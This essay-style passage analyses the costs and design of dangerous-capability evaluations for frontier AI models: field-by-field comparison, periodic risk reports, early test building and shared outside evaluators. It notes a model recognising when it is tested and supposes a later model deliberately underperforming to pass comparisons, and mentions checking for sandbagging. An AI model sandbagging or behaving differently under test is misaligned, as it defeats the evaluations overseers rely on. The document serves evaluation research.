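Models also have to be compared field by field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model close to Opus 4.8 in overall performance but much weaker at cyberattack. On Anthropic's combined capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, yet Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing novel weapons and released it with narrower biology safeguards. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the recent models, beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test that involved predicting RNA properties. It did poorly at using those predictions to design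 new sequences, so the result probably isn't alarming, but it would not have shown up in general scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

A comparison also assumes that both models tried equally hard. Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it thought it was being tested, and tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour. But a later model that deliberately underperformed would look weaker than its predecessor and pass a comparison for that reason.

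### Periodic reports instead of a verdict for each model

Anthropic's 2026 policy also moves part of the work from individual releases to Risk Reports. Each report covers all the company's models and explains how their abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. A system card then explains only how a new model changes that analysis.

The cost of the reports depends mainly on how often they are written. At one release every three weeks, Anthropic would need about 17 full assessments a year, or 456 units in the cost model. Two to four Risk Reports a year at 26.8 units each, plus 4 units of quick tests per release, would total between 122 and 175 units. The actual total would probably be higher, because two or three frontier models would typically come out between reports, and the policy requires a separate analysis of any that are significantly more capable.

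The reports also weaken the incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old one to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Under the new policy, a report only has to describe the level of risk, including any ambiguity.

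An earlier report on safeguards had a useful side effect. When staff considered weakening a protection, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A verdict on a single model doesn't put that kind of continuing pressure on a company.

In exchange, the company gives up a clear point at which it must act. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text ensures that the reports will be good. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports and on committed staff to take them seriously. The policy requires outside review only at a very high level of capability, because reviewers would see sensitive information, Anthropic has little experience with the process, and reviewers with no ties to the company are hard to find. Karnofsky would have preferred a somewhat lower level, and Anthropic has begun doing reviews before the policy requires them.

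Periodic reports can also fall behind events. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, it rated the risk that either would act against the company's intentions as very low. In August, it raised the general estimate to low because incidents in cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all received the new rating. Using one revision for four later models reduced costs, but an error in the report would have affected all four.

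### Building tests before they are needed

A developer that waits until a model saturates its tests has to build harder ones while a release is pending. Starting earlier spreads the expense over several releases and reduces the chance of a delay, though it doesn't necessarily make the tests cheaper.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out a mathematical model of this problem. They put all danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each point on it. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the sensitivity above the threshold is a constant r, the chance of missing a model that is a distance d past the threshold is

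e^(−r × d)

In their example, danger runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after an average of half a unit of further progress. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 units, and have just under a 10 per cent chance of missing the crossing altogether. If nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40 per cent with the weaker tests and to about 10 per cent with the stronger ones.

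Under the formula, cost also rises as the models to be caught get closer to the threshold. To have no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing a model that is d past the threshold, the sensitivity r multiplied by d has to be at least about 3. Catching models half as far past the threshold therefore takes twice the sensitivity. Bova and colleagues assume for simplicity that sensitivity is proportional to resources, so the cost also doubles, compared with the fourfold increase from sampling error.

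They advise developers with a limited budget to divide it between tests for what models can do now and for more serious dangers. If a developer tests only just beyond the current frontier, its estimates fall further behind over time. If it tests only for the distant threshold, it may see no sign of models approaching it and cut spending too early. Starting late costs more per month because the developer has to build the same tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

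The paper also warns about competition. In one simulation, companies fund tests generously at first, then cut back as the rewards for rapid release increase. The estimates remain accurate while the early tests still work, but deteriorate sharply once models outgrow those tests. The harm from the cuts would therefore not be visible until reversing them had become expensive.

Anthropic now has a test of AI research ability that models have not yet saturated, made up of real engineering problems that its staff have solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8. If sampling error were the only problem, about two dozen independent attempts would be enough to distinguish those rates. The test provides far better evidence than the staff survey for Opus 4.6. A suitable test can therefore bring the cost of ruling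 out a dangerous capability back down, even if neither the model nor the threshold changes. But the 85 per cent mark is the company's own estimate, and solving problems that staff have already defined is only part of a researcher's job.

Developers who build tests early may spend money on ones that turn out to be unnecessary or badly aimed. A developer might prepare a difficult virology exam and then find that the next model's most worrying ability is designing proteins. The theory is little help here because it assumes a single scale of danger and no false alarms. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out.

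### Sharing outside evaluators

Developers could also share the cost of building a test, which Mougan and colleagues count separately from the cost of running it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 units in the expensive zone are for development and that three companies split them equally. Each would pay 5 units for development and 5 to run the test. In the cost model, the maximum for a release would fall from 80 units to 40, and the average with w at 30 per cent of s would fall from 26.8 to 14.8.

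An outside organisation is the natural choice for shared work, since competitors may not want to show each other their models. It would also give the public a second opinion on findings that companies now mostly make about their own models. But outsiders usually know less about the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

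They describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they get partial access to the model's workings and substantial information. At the highest, they get full access and comprehensive information. The lowest level may be enough when a model is far below a threshold. Near a threshold, evaluators have to work to elicit the model's full capabilities and check for sandbagging, so they need much more from the developer. Each company then has to support that work separately, which reduces the saving.

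Sharing a test also means that one mistake in it can affect every company that uses it. If three companies rely on one virology exam that doesn't test an important skill, all three may clear dangerous models. Separate tests would cost more but would be less likely to all have the same gap.

Release timing is a further problem. An evaluator shared by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in November 2026 would have had to assess new models that all three were releasing within ten days of one another. It could have hired enough people to assess them all at once, who would then have had too little to do, or it could have made some of the companies wait. It could also have started earlier on unfinished versions, but then someone would have had to check that the finished models were no more capable, which requires another comparative argument.
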